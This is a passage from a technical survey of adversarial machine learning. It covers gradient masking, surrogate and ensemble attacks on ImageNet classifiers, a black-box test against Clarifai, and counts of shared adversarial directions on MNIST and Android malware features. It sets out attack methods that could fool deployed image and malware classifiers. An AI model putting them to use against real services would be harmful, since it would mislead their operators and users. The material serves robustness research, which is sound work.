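The order flips only for the two adversarially trained networks. Errors on clean images can't explain the flip, because they add the same amount to both figures in a row. Tramèr and colleagues also improved the direct attack by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, which moves the image out of the sharply curved region. To prevent masking, they trained each network on examples made on several other, fixed models, whose gradients it cannot distort. They found the same masking in adversarially trained MNIST networks, so the 0.91% in Papernot and colleagues' table may well understate how vulnerable that target was to a multi-step attack.

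### Obfuscated gradients

The rule became a standard warning sign in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The paper examines nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, ICLR, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Besides a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, the paper lists four other symptoms:

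- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, using an iterative attack adapted to the bits, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. But in their black-box test, adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered accuracy to 67%.

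Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence of masking and built a better direct attack. They ran the network normally to get its output, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for a network with adversarial training alone. The transfer test had correctly indicated masking, but it revealed only a small part of the weakness.

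Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. The stronger one trains on examples from an iterative attack, and its developers had already checked for all five symptoms. Adversarial training therefore does not necessarily mask gradients.

By 2019 researchers were applying the rule to their own proposals. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for example, compares direct and transferred attacks on its new model and cites the rule as a way to expose false security. A defence that passes may still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist of common flaws in such tests, warns that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on it.

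### Surrogates that copy the defence

The outcome of a transfer test also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the defended model. *MagNet* (2017) describes a two-part defence built from autoencoders. Detectors reject inputs that look unlike normal images, and a reformer moves the rest closer to normal images before classification. The defence was meant to withstand an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters but not those of the autoencoders.

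Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and looked for perturbations that got past all of them. They set their detectors to reject 1% of normal images, ten times as many as MagNet's, so that examples that passed them would easily pass MagNet's too. Their targeted examples fooled the defended classifier 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 norm of the perturbations rose from 1.64 without the defence to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. This attacker knew far more than the one in Papernot and colleagues' experiments, including how the defence worked.

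*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) describes an attack that requires less knowledge of the defence but more output from the target, whose logits the attacker must be able to read. The attacker makes several copies of each image he wants to alter, adds a different amount of random noise to each copy and records the target's logits for all of them. He then trains a substitute to reproduce those logits, so that it learns how the target's scores change around each image. Finally, he runs an iterative attack on the substitute and checks each candidate against the target. On an undefended MNIST network, the attack needed an average L2 perturbation of 1.57, compared with 3.10 using a substitute trained without noise and 1.25 with full access to the target.

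They tried the method on thermometer encoding and three other defences. Random feature nullification blanks out a random half of the pixels, SafetyNet adds a detector with no usable gradient, and Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. For comparison, they ran FGSM on label-only substitutes, as Papernot and colleagues had, and also made adversarial examples on four independently trained networks at once. The table shows the highest success rate for each method, with the average L2 norm in brackets.

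| Defence | Stochastic substitute | Label-only substitute | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification | 100% (2.13) | 47% (5.15) | 93% (6.31) |
| Thermometer encoding | 100% (2.79) | 69% (13.12) | 39% (7.47) |
| SafetyNet | 98% (3.37) | 0% | 17% (5.58) |
| Defense-GAN | 80% (4.00) | 7% (6.25) | 18% (6.33) |

To attack random feature nullification, the stochastic method used 70,000 training queries and then up to 900 candidates per image, while the label-only substitute used fewer than 10,000 training queries and a single-step attack, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the logits. The Defense-GAN figure rests on only 15 images. Against that defence, Hashemi and colleagues did better with a substitute trained on the correct labels of noisy digits, and fooled the target on all 100 images they tried.

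Still, the label-only results show how a transfer test can miss a masked gradient. Against thermometer encoding at ε = 8/255, almost the same budget as in the developers' own test, the label-only substitute fooled the target on only 1% of images. A tester with only that figure would have seen no sign of masking. The developers' test had revealed the masking by using a different surrogate that was itself adversarially trained.

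## Large image classifiers and ensembles of surrogates (November 2016)

The classifiers that Papernot and colleagues attacked on Amazon and Google sorted digits into ten labels and were probably shallow. Classifiers for photographs are much larger and have many more labels. Liu and colleagues measured transfer between five such networks and tested whether an attacker can also choose which wrong label the target gives. They needed no queries to make their adversarial examples, because their surrogates were publicly available networks already trained on ImageNet.

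In concurrent work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others also found untargeted transfer between ImageNet networks. The targeted results had no precedent.

### Five networks and 100 images

Three of the networks, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, share one design and differ in their number of layers. The other two, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, each have a different design. All five assign each image one of 1,000 labels, and their accuracy on ImageNet's validation images ranges from 68.3% to 74.6%.

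The test set is 100 images chosen at random from those that all five networks classify correctly. Each network misclassifies at least a quarter of the validation images, so these 100 are easier to classify than average. They may also be harder than average to push across a decision boundary.

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, but they used a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. A distortion of 23 on their scale equals 0.09 on the 0 to 1 scale.

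Their main attack searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

λ · d(x, x′) − log(1 − p_y(x′))

where p_y is the surrogate's probability for the right label, d is the distortion and λ sets how much the distortion counts. The second term is large while the surrogate is confident of the right label, and it falls to zero as p_y does. They ran Adam, a standard optimiser, for 100 steps and controlled the distortion mostly through Adam's learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

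With a learning rate of 0.125, the average distortion was between 1.2 and 1.6. Every image fooled its surrogate, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Small perturbations had transferred poorly on MNIST too. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate to 4, which brought the distortion to about 23.

### One surrogate, any wrong label

The table shows how many of the untargeted examples each network still classified correctly. Low numbers mean good transfer.

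| Crafted on | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

Off the diagonal, accuracy ranges from 5% to 39% and averages 20%. Under Gaussian noise with a distortion of 23.6, the networks still classified 67% to 86% of the images correctly, so most of the errors come from the perturbation's direction, not its size.

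Whether the two networks were related made little difference to how well adversarial examples transferred. The ResNets correctly classified 13% to 23% of the examples made on each other, and VGG-16 and GoogLeNet correctly classified a similar share of the examples made on ResNets. GoogLeNet was the weakest surrogate.

The 100 steps of optimisation also helped less than one might expect. A single step of FGSM, at nearly the same distortion, left the other networks with accuracies of 8% to 46%, or 27% on average. An attacker who wants any wrong label from a photograph classifier can therefore achieve most of the effect with one gradient.

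Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that models that misclassify a digit often give it the same wrong label. Large image classifiers also agreed on wrong labels for the examples made on VGG-16, far more often than chance would explain with a thousand labels. Among images that both networks in a pair misclassified, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair.

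Only a little of this agreement could come from labels that networks default to when a picture has a strange texture. VGG-16 labelled 15% of the altered images as jigsaw puzzles, for example, and GoogLeNet labelled 12% of them as prayer rugs. If the two networks had picked labels independently, with the frequencies that Liu and colleagues list for the most common ones, they would have agreed on those labels about 2% of the time, but they agreed 17% of the time.

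### One surrogate, a chosen label

For the targeted attack, Liu and colleagues gave each image a hand-picked target label far in meaning from the correct one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They replaced the second term of the objective with −log p_t(x′), where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target label t. Minimising this term raises that probability.

The attack succeeded on all 100 images against whichever network served as the surrogate. On the other networks, the matching rate averaged 1.6% and never exceeded 4%. The chosen label appeared among another network's five most probable labels for at most 11% of the images.

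Liu and colleagues also raised the distortion of targeted examples to about 31, because a larger perturbation had helped untargeted ones. This did not improve the matching rate, which is the share of examples that another network assigned the chosen label. The highest rate was 5%, and the average was 1.5%. Gaussian noise never produced the chosen label.

Moving each image a single step along the gradient towards a chosen label almost never worked, even on the surrogate, which assigned that label to at most 1% of the altered images.

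### The ensemble objective

An adversarial example that fools several networks should be more likely to fool another one. On this reasoning, Liu and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once, by minimising

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k p_k) + λ · d(x, x′)

where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives the chosen label on x′, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. All weights were equal in their experiments. The attack thus treats the k surrogates as one network whose output is the average of their probabilities.

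The drawback of averaging probabilities is that the average can be high even when the image doesn't fool one of the surrogates. If three surrogates give the chosen label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the average is 0.603 and the loss is −log 0.603 = 0.51. If the attacker instead takes the log of each probability and averages the logs, the loss is (0.105 + 0.105 + 4.605)/3 = 1.61. Raising the third probability from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the first loss by only 0.05, but the second by 0.77.

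The same is true of the gradient. The table lists how fast each loss falls as one surrogate's logit for the chosen label rises.

| Loss | Value | Rate for a surrogate at 0.9 | Rate for the surrogate at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the averaged probabilities | 0.51 | 0.050 | 0.0055 |
| Average of the logs | 1.61 | 0.033 | 0.33 |

With averaged probabilities, the optimiser gains nine times as much from the surrogate that the image already fools as from the one it doesn't, whereas with averaged log probabilities it gains ten times as much from the unfooled one. The cause is a factor of p(1 − p), the slope of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit, which is close to zero when p is close to 0. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) gives the same factor as the reason averaged probabilities produce weaker gradients than averaged logs.

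Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments use four surrogates, which lets the attacker ignore one with little increase in the loss. If the other three assign the chosen label a probability of 1, the loss is at most −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29, whatever the fourth outputs.

Their optimiser may have reduced the problem. They computed a separate Adam update for each of the four surrogates and summed the updates. Adam rescales each gradient by its own recent size, so a surrogate with a small gradient can still move the image about as far as the others. Even so, many of the finished images failed on one or more of the surrogates. Matching rates on the surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%, compared with 97% to 100% for attacks on a single surrogate. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the objective, which does not require any individual surrogate to give the chosen label.

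Other researchers soon changed the objective. A team in a 2017 contest averaged the logs and got higher matching rates for the same number of steps. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes its method. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) preferred to average the logits, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still does this.

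### Results on the network left out

Liu and colleagues used each of the five networks in turn as the target, with the other four as surrogates. The first three numeric columns are for targeted examples. The last column gives the target's accuracy on untargeted examples from the same kind of ensemble.

| Target | Matching rate, best single surrogate | Matching rate, ensemble | Chosen label in the top five, ensemble | Accuracy, untargeted ensemble |
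|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 87% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 88% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 86% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 51% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% | 5% |

The targeted ensemble examples had a distortion of about 30, compared with 23 for the single-surrogate examples in the table. The gain must come from using several surrogates rather than from the larger distortion, because single-surrogate examples at a distortion of 31 had matched no more than 5% of the time.

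The improvement an attacker can expect depends on the target. When Liu and colleagues left out a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, with the same design but a different depth. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no surrogate of similar design, and the matching rates on them were much lower. For an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, 11% and 24% are probably the better guide. Three of the four surrogates behind these two figures were ResNets, though, and a more varied set might have done better.

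All these percentages are counts out of 100 images, with one chosen label per image. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives a range of about 29% to 48% for the true rate when the result is 38 in 100, and 6% to 19% when it is 11 in 100. The sample is too small to rank the three ResNets in the table, but the gap between a few per cent and 38% or more is far too large to be chance.

The untargeted ensemble examples had a distortion of about 17, compared with 23 for the single-surrogate examples, yet they reduced the target's accuracy to between 0% and 6%. All of them fooled every surrogate. Liu and colleagues compare this with accuracies of "at least 12%" for single surrogates, but in their own results, examples made with VGG-16 alone reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5%. The ensemble achieved the same result on GoogLeNet with a smaller perturbation.

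Using several surrogates did not improve single-step targeted attacks. One gradient step on the ensemble gave matching rates of at most 1%, the same as on a single surrogate. Targeted transfer required both an ensemble and an iterative search. For untargeted attacks, one step on the ensemble reduced the target's accuracy to about 19% to 26%, at a distortion of 17.

It may also have required large perturbations. The 2017 contest limited the change in any pixel value to 16 out of 255, so the distortion could be at most 16, about half of what Liu and colleagues used. Two of the contest's most successful teams attacked ensembles and still reported that their targeted examples transferred badly or not at all, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The comparison is loose, because the contest also involved other networks and many defences. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) complain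 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that the field still lacks a standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which can bias comparisons between them.

### The test on Clarifai

Clarifai returns a list of tags with confidence scores for each picture a customer sends. Liu and colleagues didn't know the company's training data, its full list of tags or the type of model it used, and they didn't use queries to learn about the model. They only sent it images they had already made for the experiments on the five networks.

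First they sent the 100 original photographs, and judged the tags to be correct. Then they sent 400 adversarial examples: 200 targeted and 200 untargeted, with half of each set made on VGG-16 alone and half on the ensemble of all networks but ResNet-152. Most of the untargeted examples fooled the service, though they give no figure. The results for the targeted examples were:

| | VGG-16 alone | Ensemble of four |
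|---|---|---|
| Average distortion | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| Tags unrelated to the original image | 57% | 76% |
| Tags close to the chosen label | 2% | 18% |

Some of the hits are strikingly close to the chosen label. Clarifai had tagged a picture of a pug as "pug" and "adorable", but after an attack aimed at "sea lion", the tags included "sea seal" and "ocean". A picture of rose hips got the tags "Buddha" and "temple" after an attack aimed at "stupa" (a Buddhist monument). Other hits are doubtful. A picture of a water buffalo got the tags "pastime", "print", "illustration" and "art" when the chosen label was "rugby ball".

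Clarifai's tags don't correspond to ImageNet's labels, so matches can't be counted exactly, and all the percentages depend on subjective judgement. A judge who knows that the chosen label is "rugby ball" could see a connection in the tag "pastime" that nobody else would.

The test also lacked a noise baseline. Tags such as "illustration", "texture" and "abstract" recur in the published examples, which suggests that the service was partly reacting to a visible pattern over the photograph. On the five local networks, Gaussian noise with a distortion of 28 caused errors on 21% to 45% of the images. The size of the perturbation may therefore explain some of the 76%, and some of the difference between 76% and 57%, since the ensemble's examples were more distorted.

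The 18% is harder to dismiss because noise never produced the chosen label on any of the five networks, and increasing the distortion did not help targeted examples from a single surrogate transfer. Even if some matches were counted generously, 18 against 2 suggests that targeted examples can transfer to a commercial service.

This attack assumed much less than those on Amazon and Google, but the surrogates may have had more in common with the target than it seemed. The target's training data were unknown, and they may have closely resembled ImageNet or even included some of it.

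### Orthogonal gradients and aligned boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by supposing that different networks learn similar weights. If ImageNet networks did, their gradients at the same image should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks and averaged it over the images. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04, with the highest values between ResNets, so the gradients are almost orthogonal. This rules out the simplest form of the explanation for these networks.

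These networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. An average cosine of 0.02 is small but well above that.

A small cosine between two networks' gradients also matters more when the perturbation is large. A perturbation with a distortion of 23 along one network's gradient, at a cosine of 0.02 to another's, has a component of 0.02 × 23 = 0.46 along the second network's gradient. This is roughly a third of the distortion used in successful direct attacks on these networks, which was between about 1.2 and 1.6. The estimate is rough because it assumes a constant gradient, and the gradient actually changes along the perturbation. But it shows that nearly orthogonal gradients don't rule out transfer.

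The same arithmetic suggests one reason why ensembles help. Suppose four surrogates have gradients that are equally long and orthogonal to one another, and each gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with the target's. The sum of the four is twice as long as any one of them, so its cosine with the target's gradient is 4 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.04. The cosine rises because the part that the surrogates share with the target adds up, while the parts specific to each surrogate partly cancel.

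Liu and colleagues also used the near-orthogonality to explain why their single-step ensemble attacks failed on some images even against the surrogates. They suggested that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to that of each surrogate. This can't be right, because in the example above the sum has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four gradients, and if their lengths differ, its cosine with the longest is even higher. A single step may still fall short for other reasons, such as the curvature of the loss.

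To see how far the networks' decision boundaries agree, they took a photograph of an anemone fish and drew a plane through it. One axis was VGG-16's gradient direction and the other a random direction orthogonal to it. Each point (u, v) of the plane stands for the image

x + u·δ₁ + v·δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two directions. They asked each network for the label at every point and marked the region around the original in which it was right.

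The five regions had similar outlines. All of them were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even though that gradient is almost orthogonal to the other four networks' gradients. An image that leaves VGG-16's region in this direction will therefore soon leave the others too, which Liu and colleagues give as a partial explanation for untargeted transfer. The three ResNets also gave the same first wrong label along the gradient, "orange". Further out, the networks' labels diverged.

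Moving the image against VGG-16's gradient should make the network more confident in the right label, but in the plot the image also reached the boundary sooner in that direction than along the random axis. The gradient describes the slope at the original image, and the slope changes considerably before the boundary. This is why two networks can have nearly unrelated gradients at a point and still have similar boundaries some distance away.

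VGG-16's region also contained a small hole where only VGG-16 misclassified the image. Images in such a hole would be adversarial for VGG-16 at a small distortion but would not transfer to the other networks, which fits the poor transfer at distortions below 2.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

An untargeted example succeeds anywhere outside the region where the target model predicts the correct label, while a targeted example has to fall inside the region of one particular label. Most of the 1,000 labels have no region in the plane around the anemone fish image. Liu and colleagues counted 9 labels in the plane for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet.

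This is a good explanation for why single-step targeted attacks fail. They search along one line, and if a plane contains at most 21 labels, a line within it can't contain more. An attacker who picks a label in advance will rarely find it on that line, however large the step, so the attack usually fails even on the surrogate.

This explanation doesn't cover the optimised examples, which failed mainly on networks other than the surrogate. They reached the chosen label on the surrogate almost every time, because an iterative search can change direction at each step and isn't confined to a plane.

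A second plot helps explain that failure. Liu and colleagues used every network except ResNet-101 to make a targeted example from the same photograph, then plotted a plane through the original along the direction of this perturbation and a random direction. The four surrogates' regions for the chosen label lined up well. ResNet-101's region for that label had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. An example near the centre of the surrogates' shared region can also fall inside the smaller one, and using an ensemble pushes the search towards such a place. An example made on a single surrogate only has to lie somewhere in that surrogate's own region, most of which may be outside the other networks' regions.

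That reading is plausible, but each plot shows a single photograph, and for the one in the second plot, ResNet-101 does have a region for the chosen label. ResNet-101 gave the chosen label to only 43 of the 100 ensemble examples. For the other 57, the region may have been missing, or present but too far away for the perturbation to reach, and the plot can't show which. Neither plot shows a targeted example made on one surrogate, where the chosen label almost never transfers.

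Each plot covers only two of about 150,000 dimensions, one of them random. A different random axis or a wider plot could change the number of labels. Another single-image plot gives a reason not to assume that the regions are neat. ResNet-152's predictions for a different photograph changed from right to wrong and back more than once along VGG-16's gradient before staying wrong. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues had seen long, unbroken ranges of errors on MNIST.

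Determining whether boundaries generally lie close together requires measuring distances over many images and many directions. Tramèr and colleagues did this the following year on smaller models.

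## How many attack directions two models share (2017)

Liu and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of large networks in single planes around single photographs. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues counted the independent directions in which a small change to an input fools one model, and how many of these also fool a second. They also measured the distance between the two models' decision boundaries. They used MNIST and a collection of Android apps, and all their attacks were untargeted.

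### Why the number of directions matters

An attack such as FGSM gives one perturbation per image. An attacker can find more by requiring each new perturbation to be orthogonal to the earlier ones (its dot product with each of them is zero). If k orthogonal perturbations each fool the model, they span a k-dimensional space, which researchers call the adversarial subspace at that image. Tramèr and colleagues argued that two models' adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap the more dimensions they have.

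In the 784 dimensions of MNIST, two randomly placed 44-dimensional spaces through the same image would almost certainly meet only at that image, so their size alone would not produce an overlap. The number of directions is more useful as a measure of how precisely an attacker has to aim.

Suppose that the loss rises linearly around the image and that the label changes once the loss has risen by a certain amount. A perturbation of a given length then fools the model if its angle with the gradient is small enough, so the successful perturbations fill a cone around the gradient. The wider the cone, the more orthogonal directions it contains. An attack along a surrogate's gradient succeeds if that gradient lies inside the target's cone. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses a similar idea to estimate the overlap of several models' adversarial subspaces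 from how well their gradients align.

### Counting directions with the gradient

The method that found the most directions rests on a short lemma. For any vector g in d dimensions, the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that each have a cosine of at least α with g is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

To see why there can't be more, write ĝ for g scaled to length 1 and r₁, …, r_k for the unit vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of ĝ along orthogonal directions add up to at most its own squared length:

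(ĝ·r₁)² + … + (ĝ·r_k)² ≤ 1

Each term is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1.

Rotating k coordinate axes e₁, …, e_k can produce k such vectors. The diagonal of these axes, z = (e₁ + … + e_k)/√k, has length 1 and a cosine of 1/√k with every axis. A rotation that points z along g keeps the axes orthogonal and gives each a cosine of 1/√k with g, which is at least α because k ≤ 1/α². In three dimensions, the vectors are the three edges that meet at a corner of a cube, and g points along the diagonal from that corner, so each cosine is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

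To apply the lemma to an attack, Tramèr and colleagues used the fact that a small perturbation r raises the loss by about r·∇ₓJ. If the loss has to rise by γ before the model errs, and r may have an L2 norm of at most ε, then a perturbation of length ε succeeds when its cosine with the gradient is at least

α = γ / (ε‖∇ₓJ‖₂)

If α = 0.2, for example, there are 1/0.2² = 25 orthogonal directions. Doubling ε halves α to 0.1 and gives 100 directions. Because the count grows with the square of the budget, it means little unless the budget is also given. In an informal summary, Tramèr and colleagues mistakenly reverse these relationships and say that the count rises with γ and falls with ε.

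The same α gives a condition for transfer. If α is 0.2 for the target, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's only has to be at least 0.2, which means an angle of at most 78°.

In practice the attacker doesn't know γ, so for each image the researchers tried several values and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations. The directions come from the linear approximation, but the count includes only those that actually fooled the network.

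They left the corresponding problem for the L∞ norm open. In an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues later solved it with regular Hadamard matrices. These are square tables of +1 and −1 with orthogonal rows, in which each row of length k adds up to √k. For k = 4, one such table is:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

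The attacker repeats one of the four rows along all the pixels and multiplies it by the signs of the gradient. The resulting perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε, in the same direction as FGSM for three quarters of the pixels and in the opposite direction for the rest, so its cosine with the FGSM perturbation is 1/2. The four rows give four orthogonal perturbations. With k = 100, each perturbation agrees with FGSM on only 55% of the pixels. The number of orthogonal perturbations is again at most 1/α², where α is now their cosine with the gradient's signs. The construction only works for some values of k, such as 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100.

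### The counts on MNIST and Android apps

In the main experiment, the target was a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 300 units. The surrogate was the same network without two of those layers. Perturbations could have an L2 norm of up to 5, which is a root mean square change of 0.18 per pixel. This is about three times the distortion of the perturbations Szegedy and colleagues found for their small networks.

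Tramèr and colleagues compared three methods. The second-order method adds the loss's curvature to the linear approximation, finds the best perturbation, and then looks for the best one orthogonal to it. The convex method searches only the region of input space around the image where the network is exactly linear, and also adds one orthogonal perturbation at a time. The gradient-aligned method uses the lemma, and Tramèr and colleagues also ran it on a pair of convolutional networks.

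| Networks | Method | Transfer rate, one perturbation | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Second-order | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Gradient-aligned | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | Gradient-aligned | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The last two columns are per-image averages. For the most vulnerable images, the gradient-aligned method found more than 200 directions on the fully connected surrogate.

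The second-order method found only one direction because its first perturbation points almost exactly along the gradient. Moving orthogonally to the gradient doesn't change the loss to first order, and the curvature was too small to help. The gradient-aligned method avoids this problem by choosing k perturbations that are all equally aligned with the gradient.

The convex method fooled the surrogate on 93% of the images, but its perturbations rarely transferred. For 70% of the images, none of the perturbations fooled the target. Perturbations confined to one linear piece probably end close to the surrogate's boundary, and perturbations that ended there had also transferred poorly in earlier experiments. On the four-layer network, the convex method never found an adversarial example within the budget, while FGSM found one for every image.

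The 25 directions that Tramèr and colleagues highlight in their introduction come from two networks that differ only in depth. In that pair, 56% of the directions that fooled one network also fooled the other. The share was 15% between the convolutional networks, which differed in filter sizes and layer types. Image classifiers of the time were mostly convolutional, so the convolutional networks' average of 2.24 shared directions is the better guide to what an attacker could expect. An attacker who needs only one perturbation would still often succeed, because 69% of single perturbations transferred.

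For Android apps, they used DREBIN, a malware dataset in which each feature records whether an app has some property. They balanced the classes and reduced the number of features from about 500,000 to 1,000. Their networks exceeded 94% accuracy on this reduced data. Each feature can only be 0 or 1, so the lemma's vectors don't correspond to valid apps. Instead, they ranked the features with the saliency-map attack and divided the most influential ones into sets of at most 10, with about the same total influence in each set. No feature belongs to two sets, so the perturbations are orthogonal.

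At least one set fooled the surrogate for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 sets did so, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Flipping 10 random features didn't raise the error rate, so the choice of features mattered. These counts are in feature space, and Tramèr and colleagues did not check whether the altered malware would still be malicious.

### What 25 directions mean

A count of 25 directions doesn't mean that a model has 25 separate weaknesses. In the linear approximation, γ/‖∇ₓJ‖₂ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and the count becomes

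k = (ε / distance)²

A linear classifier has 25 orthogonal adversarial directions when the distance to its boundary is one fifth of the perturbation budget. Each direction works because it has a component along the classifier's weights. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) instead considers the space spanned by a model's gradients at many inputs. This space has one dimension for a linear classifier. A network built from piecewise linear units can have a different gradient on every piece, so its gradients can span many more dimensions.

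The word "subspace" is also too strong, because a subspace that contains a perturbation r also contains −r, which to first order lowers the loss. Tramèr and colleagues report that random perturbations of norm 5 in the spanned space fooled the fully connected surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For the convolutional pair, the figures were 80% and 63%. They don't say how they drew these perturbations, and the linear approximation's predictions vary greatly with the method used.

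The random perturbation is ε(c₁r₁ + … + c_k r_k), where the squared coefficients sum to 1. Its cosine with the gradient is (c₁ + … + c_k)/√k. If positive and negative coefficients are equally likely, half of the perturbations lower the loss, so at most half can succeed, and about 16% succeed if the individual directions only just do. If all the coefficients are positive, their sum is at least 1, so every perturbation is at least as well aligned with the gradient as the individual directions. The typical cosine is then about 0.8, however large k is.

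The reported rates fit positive coefficients much better. A perturbation that close to the gradient should transfer about as well as a single gradient step. For the convolutional networks it did, with 63% of the perturbations transferring, compared with 68% of single gradient steps. Positive coefficients would also explain why 63% of random perturbations fooled the target when only 15% of the individual directions did. The inference isn't certain, because real networks aren't linear over such distances. In one of Liu and colleagues' plots, for example, an image moved against the gradient also reached the boundary. If the inference is right, the experiment showed that the directions enclose a cone of adversarial examples, not that they span a subspace of them.

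The directions are also only approximately orthogonal. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1, and perturbations that were orthogonal before clipping may not be orthogonal afterwards.

### The distance between boundaries

If a perturbation transfers in many directions, the boundaries of the two models should lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by moving each input in a fixed direction until the predicted label changed, and measuring how far it had moved. The gap between two models' boundaries in that direction is the difference between their distances. They used an adversarial direction, a direction towards real data of another class, and a random direction. They compared three types of model, including SVMs and neural networks.

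On MNIST, the distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction averaged 1.64 in the L2 norm, while the boundaries of two models were only 0.32 apart. In the average case, an attacker who moves an image 20% further than is needed to cross the surrogate's boundary will also cross the target's. The budget of 5 from the counting experiments moves the image 3.36 beyond the surrogate's boundary, about ten times the gap between the models. This explains why larger perturbations transferred so much better in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

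The gap between the two models' boundaries was usually smaller than the distance to the boundary in the other two kinds of direction too. The models had learned similar boundaries in general, not only in the directions an attacker would use. These distances don't directly measure whether targeted attacks transfer, because two models can stop assigning the right label at nearly the same point and still assign different wrong labels beyond it.

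Adversarial training roughly doubled the gap, to 0.63. This was still well below 1.64, which helps explain why examples made on an ordinary network can fool an adversarially trained one.

The gaps were much larger when the attacker computed the adversarial direction on an SVM. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the cause was their SVM implementation, which trains a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from all the others. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* also reports poor transfer from SVMs to networks, so the cause may be more general.

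The distances also provide a rough check on the counts. With a budget of 5 and a distance of 1.64, the formula (ε / distance)² gives about 9 directions, far fewer than 44. Some of this difference comes from averaging, because images near the boundary raise the average count disproportionately. By the same formula, a digit at a distance of 0.35 would have about 200 directions. Curvature, or differences between the networks in the two experiments, could account for the rest.

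### An attack made from class means

Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether transfer is inevitable. They stated the pessimistic hypothesis that if two models have low error on the same task and small perturbations fool both, adversarial examples will transfer between them. If this were true, an accurate model could resist transferred attacks only if it also resisted direct ones.

To find conditions under which it holds, they built a perturbation without using any model. For a task with two classes, such as telling 3s from 7s, half the difference between the class means is

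δ = ½ (average 3 − average 7)

The attacker moves every image of a 3 a distance ε against δ, towards the average 7, and every image of a 7 the same distance along δ, towards the average 3. A linear classifier that separates the classes well usually has weights that point roughly from one class mean to the other, so this shift lowers its score for the correct label.

To extend the argument to other models, they treated each one as a linear classifier applied to features that the rest of the model computes. In a neural network, the last layer is the linear classifier and the layers before it compute the features. Their theorem has two conditions:

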